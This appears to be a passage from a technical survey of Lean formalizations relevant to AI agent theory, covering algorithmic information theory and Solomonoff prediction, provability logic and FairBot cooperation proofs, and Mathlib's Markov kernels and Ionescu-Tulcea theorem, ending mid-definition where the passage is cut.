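By June the project had prefix-free machines, Kraft's inequality and its converse, and lower semicomputable semimeasures, the kind of probability that Solomonoff's prior needs. *Formalization of Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, the project's June description on Reservoir (Lean's package index), says this layer is under active development and is not a finished theory with exact coding-theorem equalities. The November description, *Formalized Algorithmic Information Theory in Lean 4*, adds Solomonoff induction, monotone complexity, Shannon entropy, algorithmic statistics and several research theorems, including Milovanov's own result from FOCS 2026, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. An automatic audit searches the code for `sorry` and extra axioms.

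The library's main source is a textbook by Alexander Shen, Vladimir Uspensky and Nikolai Vereshchagin, but it covers only selected results from the book. A script generates a table that matches the book's items to Lean theorems and records which items are missing, so an author can check the table before relying on a particular theorem. For example, the November description doesn't list the coding theorem among the library's main contents. The incompleteness theorems apply to an abstract formal system with assumed properties, so using them for Peano arithmetic requires proving that it has those properties. Agents, actions and rewards are outside the library's listed scope.

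Projects that use the library must also match its version of Lean. Reservoir's *kolmogorov_complexity* (2026) lists releases for Lean 4.33.1 and 4.28 in September and one for Lean 4.35 on 15 November. Combining the library with Complexitylib requires versions of both that work with the same Mathlib. The two libraries also overlap, since Milovanov's has its own time- and space-limited machines and complexity classes.

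### Errors in printed proofs

Formalizing published work turned up mistakes, including one in Milovanov's own 2024 paper on prediction. One of its lemmas states a bound that should hold uniformly for all measures, but the library contains a counterexample. The paper's main convergence theorems still hold, but some of its other bounds needed correcting. The library also has counterexamples to several printed claims in Dinowitz's work connecting Kolmogorov complexity with dynamical systems. One proof in a 2014 paper on random strings by Cai, Downey and colleagues appears to have a gap, though they haven't confirmed it. The library proves the same theorem with a modified construction.

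Even a very good prover would have failed to prove the false lemma as stated, and an observer might have blamed the prover or the library. The final theorem could still be true. Tests of the bottleneck claim therefore have to allow for errors in the informal mathematics, even in peer-reviewed papers.

### Three open problems of Hutter's

The library has already had an outside user. In *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance*, Hou (2026) settled three open problems that Hutter posed about *information distance*, and formalized the main results on top of Milovanov's code. Up to a constant, the information distance between strings x and y is the larger of K(x|y) and K(y|x), where K(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that turns y into x.

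One of the problems asks whether the information distances between strings can match the distances in an infinite grid of whole numbers, up to a small error. Hou proved that they can't, even for a single line of numbers. Suppose there were strings x₀, x₁, x₂, … with the distance between xᵢ and xⱼ always within E of s·|i − j|, for a fixed scale s. Going from x₀ to xₙ through any xᵢ between them would then add at most 3E to the direct distance. But a counting argument like the one above shows that at most 2^(3E+C) strings can lie this close to a shortest route, where C is a constant. Each string can represent only a limited number of points on the line, so n is bounded.

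ChatGPT wrote the Lean code. It also wrote the mathematical proofs, using ideas that Hou developed in discussion with it. Hou checked that the main formal statements matched the paper. Milovanov's library supplied the optimal machine, the chain rule for the complexity of pairs, the bound on how many strings have short descriptions, and the existence of random infinite sequences, so Hou's code only had to prove what was specific to the paper. The code doesn't prove that information distance is a metric, however. Hou takes that result from Hutter.

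This is some evidence for the bottleneck claim. Hutter's problems were precisely stated, and an AI system wrote formal proofs about them within months of the library gaining prefix complexity. However, Hou and ChatGPT worked out the arguments in ordinary mathematics, so the example shows that a library makes results easier to check, but not that a prover with the same library would have found them alone.

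### The Solomonoff prior

Predicting a sequence calls for a machine that can go on producing output indefinitely. A *monotone machine* reads a stream of bits and writes another stream, and it never takes back what it has written. Feed a universal monotone machine U with fair coin flips. The Solomonoff prior M(y) is the probability that its output begins with y. As a formula,

M(y) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the inputs p that are just long enough to make U's output begin with y. Having seen x, the predictor gives the next bit b the probability M(xb)/M(x).

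Theorists also define the prior as a weighted mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a framework for learning among several agents, gives the i-th hypothesis the weight 2^(−K(i)) and adds up the weighted probabilities. According to Sterkenburg, the machine and mixture definitions describe the same class of priors as the choice of machine and weights varies. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026), written largely at the research organisation Timaeus, uses the machine definition.

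M is a *semimeasure*, which means that the probabilities of a string's two one-bit continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. For example, a toy machine could read one fair bit, then write 01 and nothing more if the bit is 0, or write 1s forever if it is 1. Its output begins with 01 with probability 1/2, but never begins with 010 or 011. U can run this machine and many others like it, so its output probabilities have the same kind of gap. We can't remove the programs that stop writing, because no program can decide in general which ones will.

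A Lean definition only needs inequalities where a probability measure has equations:

```lean
structure Semimeasure where
  m : List Bool → ENNReal
  start : m [] ≤ 1
  split : ∀ x, m (x ++ [false]) + m (x ++ [true]) ≤ m x
```

`ENNReal` is the type of non-negative real numbers with infinity added. Mathlib's measures must be additive, so the library's theorems about measures don't apply directly to M.

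Theorists accept this inconvenience because of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam, which Sterkenburg presents in a short form. Given any computable predictor, one can build a computable sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives probability at most 1/2. The predictor never learns this sequence, so no computable predictor succeeds on every computable sequence. For a similar reason, no program can list all the computable probability measures.

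A program can, however, list all *lower semicomputable* semimeasures, those whose values a program can approximate ever more closely from below. M belongs to this class and *dominates* it, which means that for each ν in the class there is a constant c > 0 with M(x) ≥ c·ν(x) for every x. The forecasts M(xb)/M(x) are harder to compute than M, since they are only limit computable.

Sterkenburg doubts that semimeasures are worth using if one gives up on computability anyway. A mixture of all computable probability measures is a true measure and also learns every computable law. This alternative is attractive in Lean, where classical logic lets one define the mixture without a program that lists the measures. But theorems about M or how computable it is still require the semimeasure.

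### What the library proves about prediction

The basic guarantee follows from dominance. A forecast's *log loss* is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the bit that occurred. Because the probabilities of successive bits multiply, the total loss on a sequence x is −log₂ of the probability given to all of x. If M(x) ≥ c·ν(x), then M's total loss exceeds ν's by at most log₂(1/c). For c = 1/1024, the excess is at most 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. Milovanov's library had lemmas on mixtures and dominance by June, and Solomonoff induction by November.

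The library also proves convergence for a predictor that uses one hypothesis at a time. After seeing x, this predictor picks the computable measure Q with the lowest score

3·K(Q) − log₂ Q(x),

which trades the complexity of the hypothesis against how badly it fits. Suppose a fair coin has complexity 5 and "always 1" has complexity 20. After n ones, the coin scores 15 + n and "always 1" scores 60, so the predictor prefers the coin until n passes 45. Milovanov's theorem states that if a computable measure generates the data, this predictor's forecasts approach the true probabilities on every sequence that is random for that measure. The sum of its squared errors is finite on each such sequence, and so is its expected value.

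Another part of the library deals with sequences in which only some bits follow a pattern. Suppose every second bit copies the one before it, but the others follow no computable pattern. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane showed in 2011 that Solomonoff's predictor learns to forecast the copied bits if its probabilities are first rescaled to sum to one. Without the rescaling, it can fail on very simple patterns. Because the missing probability in a semimeasure can change which theorems are true, a formal statement must specify which version of the predictor it uses.

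### From prediction to action

In all of these theorems, the predictor's forecasts do not affect the data. AIXI also uses a universal mixture, but it chooses actions to maximise expected reward, and its actions affect what it sees. Such an agent can predict the results of its own actions accurately and still make poor decisions. Suppose it can play one of two slot machines each round and sees only that machine's payout. If its prior makes the left machine look slightly better, it may play left forever, predict the left machine's payouts perfectly, and never learn that the right one pays more.

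The passive theorems apply to actions and observations written as a single sequence if both the environment and the agent's policy are computable, because together they generate the sequence by a computable law. But AIXI's policy isn't computable, or even limit computable, as Leike and Hutter (2018) proved in *On the computability of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*. The resulting sequence therefore need not follow any computable law, and the passive theorems don't apply to it.

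Hutter treats actions as inputs. An environment gives a probability to each series of observations given a series of actions, and the universal mixture is a mixture of such environments. In Lean, the inequality in `Semimeasure` would have to hold separately for each action, so that the probabilities of the observations that could follow the action sum to at most the probability of the observations so far. The sum can be smaller, so anyone formalizing this would also have to decide what reward, if any, the agent receives with the remaining probability.

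## Provability logic and agents that reason about proofs

FairBot is a prisoner's dilemma player that cooperates if it can find a proof that its opponent will. The argument that two FairBots cooperate takes only a few lines, but checking it in Lean requires a library that treats formulas and proofs as objects and shows that a theory of arithmetic can prove statements about its own proofs. A downstream project called Formalized Formal Logic does both.

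### What arithmetic proves about its own proofs

Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, with induction for every formula. Its sentences are only about numbers, so to express statements about proofs, logicians assign each formula and each proof a number, called its Gödel number. A mechanical calculation can check whether p is the number of a correct proof of the formula with number x, and an arithmetical formula Proof(p, x) can express this check. The *provability predicate* is the formula "there is a p such that Proof(p, x)". The sentence □P applies this predicate to the Gödel number of P, so it means that PA proves P.

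The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three properties of the predicate that Martin Löb singled out, now called the *derivability conditions*:

- D1: if PA proves P, then PA proves □P.
- D2: PA proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q).
- D3: PA proves □P → □□P.

D1 holds because PA can verify any particular proof by calculation. D2 holds because a proof of P → Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q. D3 is the hardest to prove, since proving it means carrying out the argument for D1 inside PA.

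Löb's theorem states that PA proves □P → P only if PA proves P. This holds even though □P → P is true for every sentence P, since everything PA proves is true. To prove the theorem, suppose PA proves □P → P.

1. A self-reference lemma, similar to Kleene's theorem for programs, gives a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S → P).
2. By D1 and D2, PA proves □S → (□□S → □P).
3. D3 supplies □S → □□S, so PA proves □S → □P, and by the assumption □S → P.
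4. By step 1, this is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. By D1 it proves □S, and by step 3 it proves P.

If P is a contradiction, written ⊥, then □P → P means that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, PA can prove this only if it also proves ⊥. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### GL and Solovay's theorem

Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, keeps the box and leaves out the numbers. Its formulas consist of letters, the usual connectives and □. Its axioms are the propositional tautologies, D2 and

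□(□p → p) → □p,

which is Löb's theorem as a formula. From φ and φ → ψ one may infer ψ, and from φ one may infer □φ. D3 follows from these.

A translation of a modal formula into arithmetic replaces each letter with an arithmetical sentence and each box with the provability predicate. Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that GL proves a formula if and only if PA proves all its translations. Theorems about agents mostly need the easier direction, soundness, which lets a short proof in GL establish that PA proves the translations. The converse is harder to prove and shows that GL needs no further axioms.

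A program can decide which formulas GL proves, although no program can decide which sentences PA proves. The program uses finite models made of "worlds" joined by arrows, where □φ is true at a world if φ is true at every world it has an arrow to. GL proves exactly the formulas true at every world of every finite model whose arrows are transitive and never lead from a world to itself. At a world with no outgoing arrows, □φ is true for every φ, even ⊥.

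GL also has a *fixed-point theorem*, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975. If every p in φ(p) lies inside a box, then some formula ψ without p satisfies ψ ↔ φ(ψ), and any two such formulas are provably equivalent. For φ(p) = ¬□p, which corresponds to "this sentence is unprovable", the fixed point is ¬□⊥, the statement that PA is consistent.

### The Formalized Formal Logic project

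*Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (Saitou and Noguchi, 2026) describes a Lean library that covers all of this. The library's proofs of both incompleteness theorems became free of `sorry` on 4 September 2024, and its proof of Solovay's theorem did on 6 April 2025.

Earlier projects had proved the incompleteness theorems in other systems, starting with Shankar in 1986. But Russell O'Connor's development took some facts needed for the second theorem as axioms, and Lawrence Paulson's proof of it used finite sets instead of numbers. Saitou and Noguchi know of no earlier proof of the second theorem entirely within arithmetic, and no earlier formalization of Solovay's theorem in any proof assistant. If they are right, Mathlib had neither in September 2026. Others had formalized Löb's theorem. In *Drafts*, Gross lists a 2016 paper with Jack Gallagher and Benya Fallenstein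 that proves variations of the theorem in the proof assistant Agda, and Saitou and Noguchi credit Bailitis with versions in Isabelle and Rocq.

The main library, *Foundation*, depends on Mathlib, according to its Reservoir page. It has its own definitions of formulas, deductions and theories, but takes its notion of computability from Mathlib. In its version of Church's theorem, for example, the set of theorems of a suitable theory does not satisfy Mathlib's `ComputablePred`. An author can therefore use facts about programs and proofs in the same file.

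Proving the second incompleteness theorem requires showing that PA proves many facts about formulas and proofs. Writing those PA proofs out directly would mean building derivations in one formal system, defined in Lean, about another that is coded as numbers. Saitou and Noguchi avoid most of this work with the completeness theorem for first-order logic, which says that a theory proves every sentence that is true in all its models. To show that a weak arithmetic called IΣ₁ proves a sentence, they take an arbitrary model of IΣ₁ and prove in ordinary Lean that the sentence is true in it.

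IΣ₁ allows induction only for formulas of a simple kind, so each induction needs a check that such a formula can define the property. Aesop, a Lean proof-search tool, does most of these checks automatically. A few formulas still have to be written out in full, including the one expressing a theory's consistency.

This method shows that a formal proof exists but gives no bound on its length. A theorem about an agent that examines only proofs of up to a million symbols would need a further argument.

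**An interface for provability.** The library also separates what a provability predicate must satisfy from how one constructs it. In condensed form, the definition is:

```lean
structure Provability (T₀ T : Theory L) where
  prov : Semisentence L 1
  bew_def {σ : Sentence L} :
    T ⊢ σ → T₀ ⊢ prov/[⌜σ⌝]
```

Here `prov` is a formula with one free variable, and `bew_def` is D1: if T proves σ, then the possibly weaker theory T₀ proves that σ is provable. The classes `HBL2` and `HBL3` add D2 and D3. The library proves Löb's theorem for any predicate that satisfies all three conditions and any theory with the self-reference lemma. It then constructs the standard predicate and proves that this predicate meets them.

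Different provability predicates can agree about which sentences are provable and still behave differently. J. Barkley Rosser's version roughly requires a proof of P with no smaller proof of ¬P. In a consistent theory, the sentences with such proofs are exactly the ordinarily provable ones. The library contains a proof that the theory proves its own consistency when "provable" has Rosser's meaning, so this predicate can't satisfy both of the derivability conditions D2 and D3. If a conjecture specifies only that an agent "looks for a proof", whoever formalizes it has to choose a predicate, and the choice can change whether the conjecture is true.

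The library contains a proof of a general version of Solovay's theorem, which determines the modal formulas that a theory T proves under every translation. The result depends on the *height* of T, the smallest n for which T proves □ⁿ⊥ (⊥ preceded by n boxes), or infinity if there is no such n. If the height is infinite, the formulas are the theorems of GL. If the height is a finite n, they are the theorems of GL with □ⁿ⊥ added as an axiom. PA has infinite height. Adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent theory of height 1, because the new theory proves its own inconsistency.

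Provability logic also covers what a different theory U proves about provability in T. Lev Beklemishev completed the classification of the modal logics that arise this way, and the library includes a proof of his theorem. If U is the set of all true sentences of arithmetic and T proves only truths, the resulting logic, called S, describes what is true about provability, whereas GL describes what PA can prove about it. S adds □φ → φ to the theorems of GL but lacks the rule that if φ is a theorem, so is □φ.

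The proofs of two results in provability logic still contain `sorry`. One is *uniform completeness*, which says that a single choice of arithmetical sentences for the letters works for every formula that GL does not prove. The other identifies D, a logic between GL and S, as the logic of what T plus a reflection principle proves about provability in T. The reflection principle says that if T proves a sentence of a certain simple form, then that sentence is true. The missing piece is a formula that defines truth for sentences of limited complexity. Neither gap affects the classification theorem or the FairBot argument.

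The library has a larger gap for agents that search for proofs in set theory. Its concrete incompleteness theorems apply to theories in the language of arithmetic. Transferring them to set theory requires a formal account of how one theory can interpret another, which Saitou and Noguchi haven't yet developed.

The first complete versions of the three main theorems contained no AI-generated code. Noguchi later used Anthropic's Claude to reorganise the provability-logic repository and prove the classification theorem, which together took about three weeks of actual work. A person chose the overall strategy, wrote the formal statements and suggested steps such as an induction on formulas, and Claude filled in the proofs.

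They also let an AI system formalize, on its own, the theorem that PA can't prove that every Goodstein sequence ends. These sequences of numbers first grow enormously and then fall to zero. The code has no `sorry` and no extra axioms, but they don't count it among their results because they haven't finished checking its definitions and statements.

### Two FairBots

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) treats an agent as an arithmetical formula with one free variable. The agent cooperates if the formula is true of the opponent's Gödel number. FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. This definition refers to FairBot's own Gödel number, and the theorem `parameterized_diagonal` in *Foundation* allows such self-reference.

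Suppose two differently written FairBots play each other. Let A be the sentence "the first cooperates" and B the sentence "the second cooperates". Then PA proves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

| Step | Reason | Theorem in *Foundation* |
|---|---|---|
| A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A | definition of FairBot | `parameterized_diagonal` |
| A ∧ B ↔ □A ∧ □B | propositional logic | rules of deduction |
| □A ∧ □B ↔ □(A ∧ B) | D1 and D2 | `provable_D1`, `provable_D2` |
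| A ∧ B ↔ □(A ∧ B) | the two lines above | rules of deduction |
| A ∧ B | Löb's theorem | `löb_theorem` |

The proof of the third line starts from the tautology A ∧ B → A. D1 gives □(A ∧ B → A), and D2 then gives □(A ∧ B) → □A. The same argument works for B. For the other direction, D1 applied to the tautology A → (B → A ∧ B), followed by two uses of D2, gives □A → (□B → □(A ∧ B)).

Löb's theorem needs only the implication from □(A ∧ B) to A ∧ B, so it is enough that each program cooperates *if* it finds a proof. In roughly the library's notation, the theorem is:

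```lean
theorem fairbots [𝔅.HBL] {A B : Sentence L}
    (hA : T ⊢ 𝔅 B ➝ A) (hB : T ⊢ 𝔅 A ➝ B) :
    T ⊢ A ⋏ B := by
  apply löb_theorem (𝔅 := 𝔅)
  sorry
```

The `sorry` stands for the second to fourth lines of the table, which are routine. 𝔅 can be any predicate that satisfies the interface, so the theorem doesn't depend on how formulas are numbered.

A small change to the programs reverses the outcome. Suppose each one cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other defects. Then ¬A ↔ □¬B and ¬B ↔ □¬A, and the same argument proves ¬A ∧ ¬B, so both defect. An informal description such as "cooperates if it expects cooperation" could fit either pair of programs.

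#### Do mutual definitions need a stronger theorem?

The sentences A and B refer to each other, but the one-variable fixed-point theorem is enough to construct them. Substituting the second equivalence into the first gives A ↔ □□A. The theorem provides an A that satisfies this, and B can then be defined as □A. *Foundation* also has a fixed-point theorem for two sentences at once, `multidiagonal`, which produces A and B directly.

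Barasz and colleagues extend this to all *modal agents*, whose actions depend only on what is provable about the opponent's actions against them and against simpler modal agents. To find out what two such agents do, we first work out their games with the simpler agents, then substitute one agent's formula into the other's and solve for a single letter. For two FairBots, the equation is p ↔ □□p and the solution is "true". The self-recognising player isn't a modal agent, because it treats two equivalent programs differently.

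Applying this in Lean requires one more lemma. By the project's theorem, two *modal formulas* that solve the same equation are equivalent, but A is a sentence of arithmetic. Barasz and colleagues use a stronger version, in which GL proves that if p and q both solve the equation, and provably so, then p ↔ q. By soundness, this version also applies to sentences of arithmetic. A general theorem about modal agents would require deriving it in Lean, but the FairBot proof above doesn't need it.

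#### Opponents that ignore the other player

DefectBot always defects, so FairBot cooperates with it if and only if □⊥ is true. PA is consistent, so □⊥ is false and FairBot defects, but by the second incompleteness theorem PA can't prove that it does. GL describes what the agents can prove about each other, but working out what they actually do requires S, because ¬□⊥ is a theorem of S and not of GL.

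FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which always cooperates and which a self-interested player could exploit. PrudentBot fixes this with a second test. It cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it.

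FairBot passes the second test because PA+1 has the axiom ¬□⊥, which is equivalent to FairBot defecting against DefectBot. PrudentBot's other test is the same as FairBot's, so the two cooperate by the argument in the table. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it couldn't cooperate with a copy of itself.

One box is enough to describe PrudentBot, because "PA+1 proves φ" means the same as □(¬□⊥ → φ). Agents that search for proofs in unrelated theories would generally need a box for each theory. Saitou and Noguchi leave logics with several boxes to future work.

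#### From formulas to programs

A formula has a truth value even if no one computes it, but a program must stop to return a move. A FairBot program that tried every possible proof would run forever against DefectBot. The usual remedy is to search only proofs up to some length N and defect if none shows that the opponent cooperates. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of bounded length and uses it to show that FairBots with a large enough limit still cooperate with each other.

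*Foundation* can express "provable by a proof whose Gödel number is below a given bound", and it constructs sentences that a theory can prove only with extremely large proofs. A proof of n characters has a Gödel number of roughly 2ⁿ, so a limit on the number is a crude limit on length. The bounded Löb's theorem needs a finer measure of length, because its argument depends on how long a proof PA needs to show that a proof of a given length exists.

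These formulas are also not fully connected to the `Code` programs in Mathlib. *Foundation* includes a proof that for any set a program can list, some arithmetical formula is provable for exactly the members of the set. This makes it possible to state in arithmetic that program c returns "cooperate" on input d. The argument for FairBot requires PA itself to prove that the program cooperates if a suitable proof exists. That is a stronger fact about the program and has to be proved separately.

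### Deciding GL automatically

Since GL is decidable, a computer can settle questions about small modal agents. Barasz and colleagues checked their results with a program that two of them had written. The FairBot theorem corresponds to one formula of GL. Writing ⊡φ for φ ∧ □φ, it is

⊡(p ↔ □q) ∧ ⊡(q ↔ □p) → p ∧ q.

To see that it is true in every finite model, take a world where the assumptions hold and start with the worlds it reaches that have no outgoing arrows. In those worlds □q and □p are automatically true, so p and q are true. Then work backwards along the arrows. Each world has arrows only to worlds where p and q are true, so □q and □p are true in it, and so are p and q.

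The proof assistant HOL Light can prove formulas like this automatically. *Mechanising Gödel–Löb Provability Logic in HOL Light* (Maggesi and Perini Brogi, 2023) presents a tactic for GL, which is a program that constructs proofs. The tactic searches for a proof in a *labelled calculus*, in which each formula carries a label for the world where it should hold. If the search succeeds, HOL Light returns a theorem that GL proves the formula. If the search fails, the labels describe a model in which the formula is false.

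Saitou and Noguchi formalized almost the same calculus in Lean. They defined proof search as a function in Lean's logic, which requires a proof that the function always finishes. They supplied that proof, but its technical constraints prevent the function from being used as a tactic. Maggesi and Perini Brogi instead rely on a published pen-and-paper proof that the search ends. This is safe because HOL Light checks every theorem their tactic produces, so an error in that proof could at worst leave the tactic running forever.

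Lean tactics are also programs whose output the kernel checks, so someone could write a tactic for GL in the HOL Light style. It would be particularly useful in Lean, because the Lean library can turn a theorem of GL into a theorem about PA. Until such a tactic exists, a Lean author has to prove the FairBot formula by hand or with an AI prover, for example by formalizing the argument about worlds.

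### Agents that others have put into Lean

Several people have already formalized such agents. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), Berns's ModalAgents project covers the modal agents of the 2014 paper, with no limit on proof length. The 2026 paper's library adds resource limits and lets agents see each other's code fully or only in part. It builds on *Foundation* and uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard three. According to the paper, it appears to be the first formalization of this subject with limited resources.

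*Proving Your Way to Cooperation*, an ICML 2026 paper, also concerns agents with bounded proof search and claims the first Lean formalization of proof-based games. It is apparently the work that *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, credits to Duclaux and colleagues. The paper defines nine programs, which form 45 pairs, counting each program paired with itself. People proved the outcome for every pair, and an AI pipeline then proved 40 of these outcomes again without human help. The researchers used the outcomes to list the Nash equilibria of the game in which each player chooses a program.

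This supports the bottleneck claim for routine theorems, because an AI system could do most of the proofs once someone had written the definitions. But people had already proved all 45, so the result is little evidence of how a prover would do on an open conjecture. Better libraries also wouldn't be enough to solve the first open problem in the 2014 paper, which is to find a natural definition of an optimal modal agent. A prover can't begin until someone proposes a definition.

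Some agents avoid proofs altogether. *Math for AI safety* describes players that simulate their opponent but, with a small probability, act without simulating. This prevents the endless simulation that traps the move-copying player from the section on computability. If each level has a 5% chance of acting immediately, the chain of simulations ends with probability 1 and goes beyond 100 levels less than 1% of the time. Stating this in Lean requires programs that flip coins and a probability measure on their results.

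## Measure-theoretic probability and random histories

An agent that acts randomly, or acts in a random environment, produces a random history. Many theorems about such agents concern the whole infinite history, such as the claim that, with probability 1, the agent eventually tries every option. Stating such a theorem in Lean requires a probability measure on infinite histories. Mathlib can build this measure from a description of what the agent and the environment do at each step.

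### Measures and random variables

For a finite experiment, it is enough to list the outcomes with their probabilities. This doesn't work for an infinite sequence of fair coin flips, because every sequence has probability 0. Mathematicians therefore assign probabilities to sets of sequences. For instance, the set of sequences that start with heads has probability 1/2. Some sets are too irregular to be given a probability, so one also has to choose which sets are *measurable*. A *probability measure* assigns each measurable set a number from 0 to 1, and assigns 1 to the whole space. If countably many measurable sets don't overlap, the probability of their union is the sum of their probabilities.

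In Lean, `[MeasurableSpace Ω]` specifies the measurable sets of Ω, `P : Measure Ω` is a measure on them, and `[IsProbabilityMeasure P]` is the assumption that P(Ω) = 1. A *random variable*, such as the agent's third action, is a measurable function on Ω. Its *law* assigns to each set of values the probability that the variable falls in that set.

Textbooks assume that random variables are measurable, but Lean requires a proof each time. In *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* (2025), Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues describe how tedious this became. They introduced the statement `HasLaw X μ P`, which means that X is measurable and has law μ under P.

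### Markov kernels

*Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) uses the weather as a first example. If today is good, tomorrow is good with probability 0.8. If today is bad, tomorrow is good with probability 0.4. A *Markov kernel* from X to Y is a rule of this kind, which assigns to each point of X a probability measure on Y. (It has nothing to do with the kernel that checks Lean's proofs.) Mathlib's definition is, in condensed form:

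```lean
structure Kernel (X Y : Type*)
    [MeasurableSpace X] [MeasurableSpace Y] where
  toFun : X → Measure Y
  measurable' : Measurable toFun
```

The second field requires the measure to depend measurably on the point. In the weather example, this holds automatically because every function on a finite set of this kind is measurable. The class `IsMarkovKernel` adds the requirement that each measure has total mass 1.

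An agent's policy is a Markov kernel from histories to actions, and an environment is a Markov kernel from a history and an action to the next observation. A policy without randomness is a *deterministic* kernel, which puts probability 1 on a single action for each history.

*Composition* runs one kernel after another and forgets the middle step. Composing the weather kernel with itself gives the forecast for the day after tomorrow. Starting from a good day, the chance of good weather then is

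0.8 · 0.8 + 0.2 · 0.4 = 0.72.

Starting from a bad day, it is 0.4 · 0.8 + 0.6 · 0.4 = 0.56.

The *composition-product*, written κ ⊗ₖ η, keeps the middle step. Here κ goes from X to Y, and η goes from X × Y to Z, so the second step may depend on both earlier values. When the sets are finite, the probability of the pair (y, z) starting from x is the probability that κ gives y times the probability that η then gives z. Starting from a good day, the next two days have these probabilities:

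| | then good | then bad |
|---|---|---|
| **tomorrow good** | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **tomorrow bad** | 0.08 | 0.12 |

Composition works for all kernels in Mathlib, but the composition-product requires *s-finite* kernels, which are countable sums of kernels with bounded total mass. If a kernel isn't s-finite, the composition-product is zero and Lean reports no error. Every Markov kernel is s-finite, so this problem only arises with more general kernels.

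### Conditional distributions and posteriors

*Disintegration* reverses the composition-product. It splits a joint distribution of two quantities into the distribution of one and a kernel that gives the distribution of the other conditional on the first. In the table, tomorrow is good with probability 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8. If tomorrow is good, the day after is good with probability 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, as in the original kernel.

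Division fails if the first quantity is a real number, because each value may have probability 0. Mathlib's theorem also covers this case. A kernel from X to Y × Z with bounded total mass has a disintegration if Z is a *standard Borel* space and either X is countable or countably many sets generate all the measurable sets of Y. Standard Borel spaces include countable sets with all subsets measurable, the real numbers, and infinite sequences of elements of such spaces. For a single joint measure, X is one point, so only the condition on Z remains.

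The proof cuts Y into finitely many cells, then into finer and finer ones. For the cell B that contains y, it computes the share of B's mass for which the second quantity lies in a set C. This share converges as the cells shrink, except on a set of probability 0, and the limit gives the conditional probability of C. The condition on Y makes it possible to choose countably many partitions that are fine enough.

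The same theorem gives *posteriors*, an agent's beliefs after it has seen some data. Take a prior μ on hypotheses and a kernel κ from hypotheses to data. Mathlib forms their joint law, swaps the two coordinates and disintegrates the result, which requires the space of hypotheses to be standard Borel. Suppose that good and bad weather today are equally likely, and we learn only that tomorrow will be good. The posterior probability that today is good is

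(0.5 · 0.8) / (0.5 · 0.8 + 0.5 · 0.4) = 2/3.

Mathlib's general version of Bayes' formula assumes that data with probability 0 under the prior also have probability 0 under almost every hypothesis. This always holds when there are countably many hypotheses, so a Lean author can use the formula for any countable class of environments.

A conditional distribution is unique only up to events of probability 0. This is harmless in most of statistics, but it matters for an agent that decides by conditioning on its own action. If the agent is certain that it will take the left door, any distribution counts as a correct conditional distribution of what happens if it takes the right door, even one that gives disaster probability 1. An author who defines such an agent with Mathlib's `condDistrib` can't prove anything useful about the right door without further assumptions. An environment kernel avoids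 the problem because it gives a distribution over the next observation for every action, even those the agent never takes.

### The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem

Repeated composition-products give the law of a history of any finite length. The Ionescu-Tulcea theorem extends these laws to infinite sequences. Suppose that for each n, a Markov kernel κₙ takes the entries x₀, …, xₙ and gives the distribution of the next one. Then for every starting point x₀, there is exactly one probability measure on infinite sequences under which, for every n, the first n entries after x₀ have the distribution given by κ₀ ⊗ₖ … ⊗ₖ κₙ₋₁ at x₀. The theorem holds for arbitrary measurable spaces.

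*A Formalization of the Ionescu-Tulcea Theorem in Mathlib* (Marion, 2025) explains the proof. The kernels give a probability to every *cylinder*, a set of sequences in which membership depends on only finitely many entries. By Carathéodory's extension theorem, these probabilities extend to a measure if the probabilities of cylinders A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … tend to 0 whenever no sequence belongs to all of them.

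1. Suppose instead that the probabilities all stay above some ε > 0.
2. The probability of each Aₙ is an average, over the possible values of x₁, of its probability given x₁. Some x₁ must therefore keep all these conditional probabilities at or above ε.
3. Repeating the argument gives x₂, x₃ and so on.
4. Each Aₙ depends on only finitely many entries. Once the argument has fixed those, the conditional probability of Aₙ is either 0 or 1, and it is at least ε, so it is 1.
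5. The sequence x₁, x₂, … therefore lies in every Aₙ, which contradicts the assumption that they have nothing in common.

Mathlib's version of the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem is slightly more general than the textbook one. The kernel `traj κ a` takes a history up to time `a` and returns the law of the whole sequence, which begins with that history. Mathlib also defines `trajMeasure`, which starts from a distribution for the first entry.

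Johannes Hölzl proved the theorem in Isabelle in 2017 for sequences whose entries all come from the same space. That would be enough for an agent with fixed sets of actions and observations. But according to Degenne, the main formalizations of kernels in Isabelle and Rocq don't cover disintegration or conditional distributions, so Lean's library is more complete for agents that learn.

### The law of an agent's history

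Let A be the set of actions and O the set of observations, which may include rewards. One round consists of an action from the policy followed by an observation from the environment, so its kernel is the composition-product of the two. With the routine declarations left out, the law of the history is:

```lean
noncomputable def historyLaw
    (p₀ : Measure A)
    (p : (n : ℕ) → Kernel (Iic n → A × O) A)
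    (e₀ : Kernel A O)
    (e : (n : ℕ) → Kernel ((Iic n → A × O) × A) O)
    [∀ n, IsMarkovKernel (p n)]
    [∀ n, IsMarkovKernel (e n)] :
    Measure (ℕ → A × O) :=
  Kernel.trajMeasure (X := fun _ => A × O)
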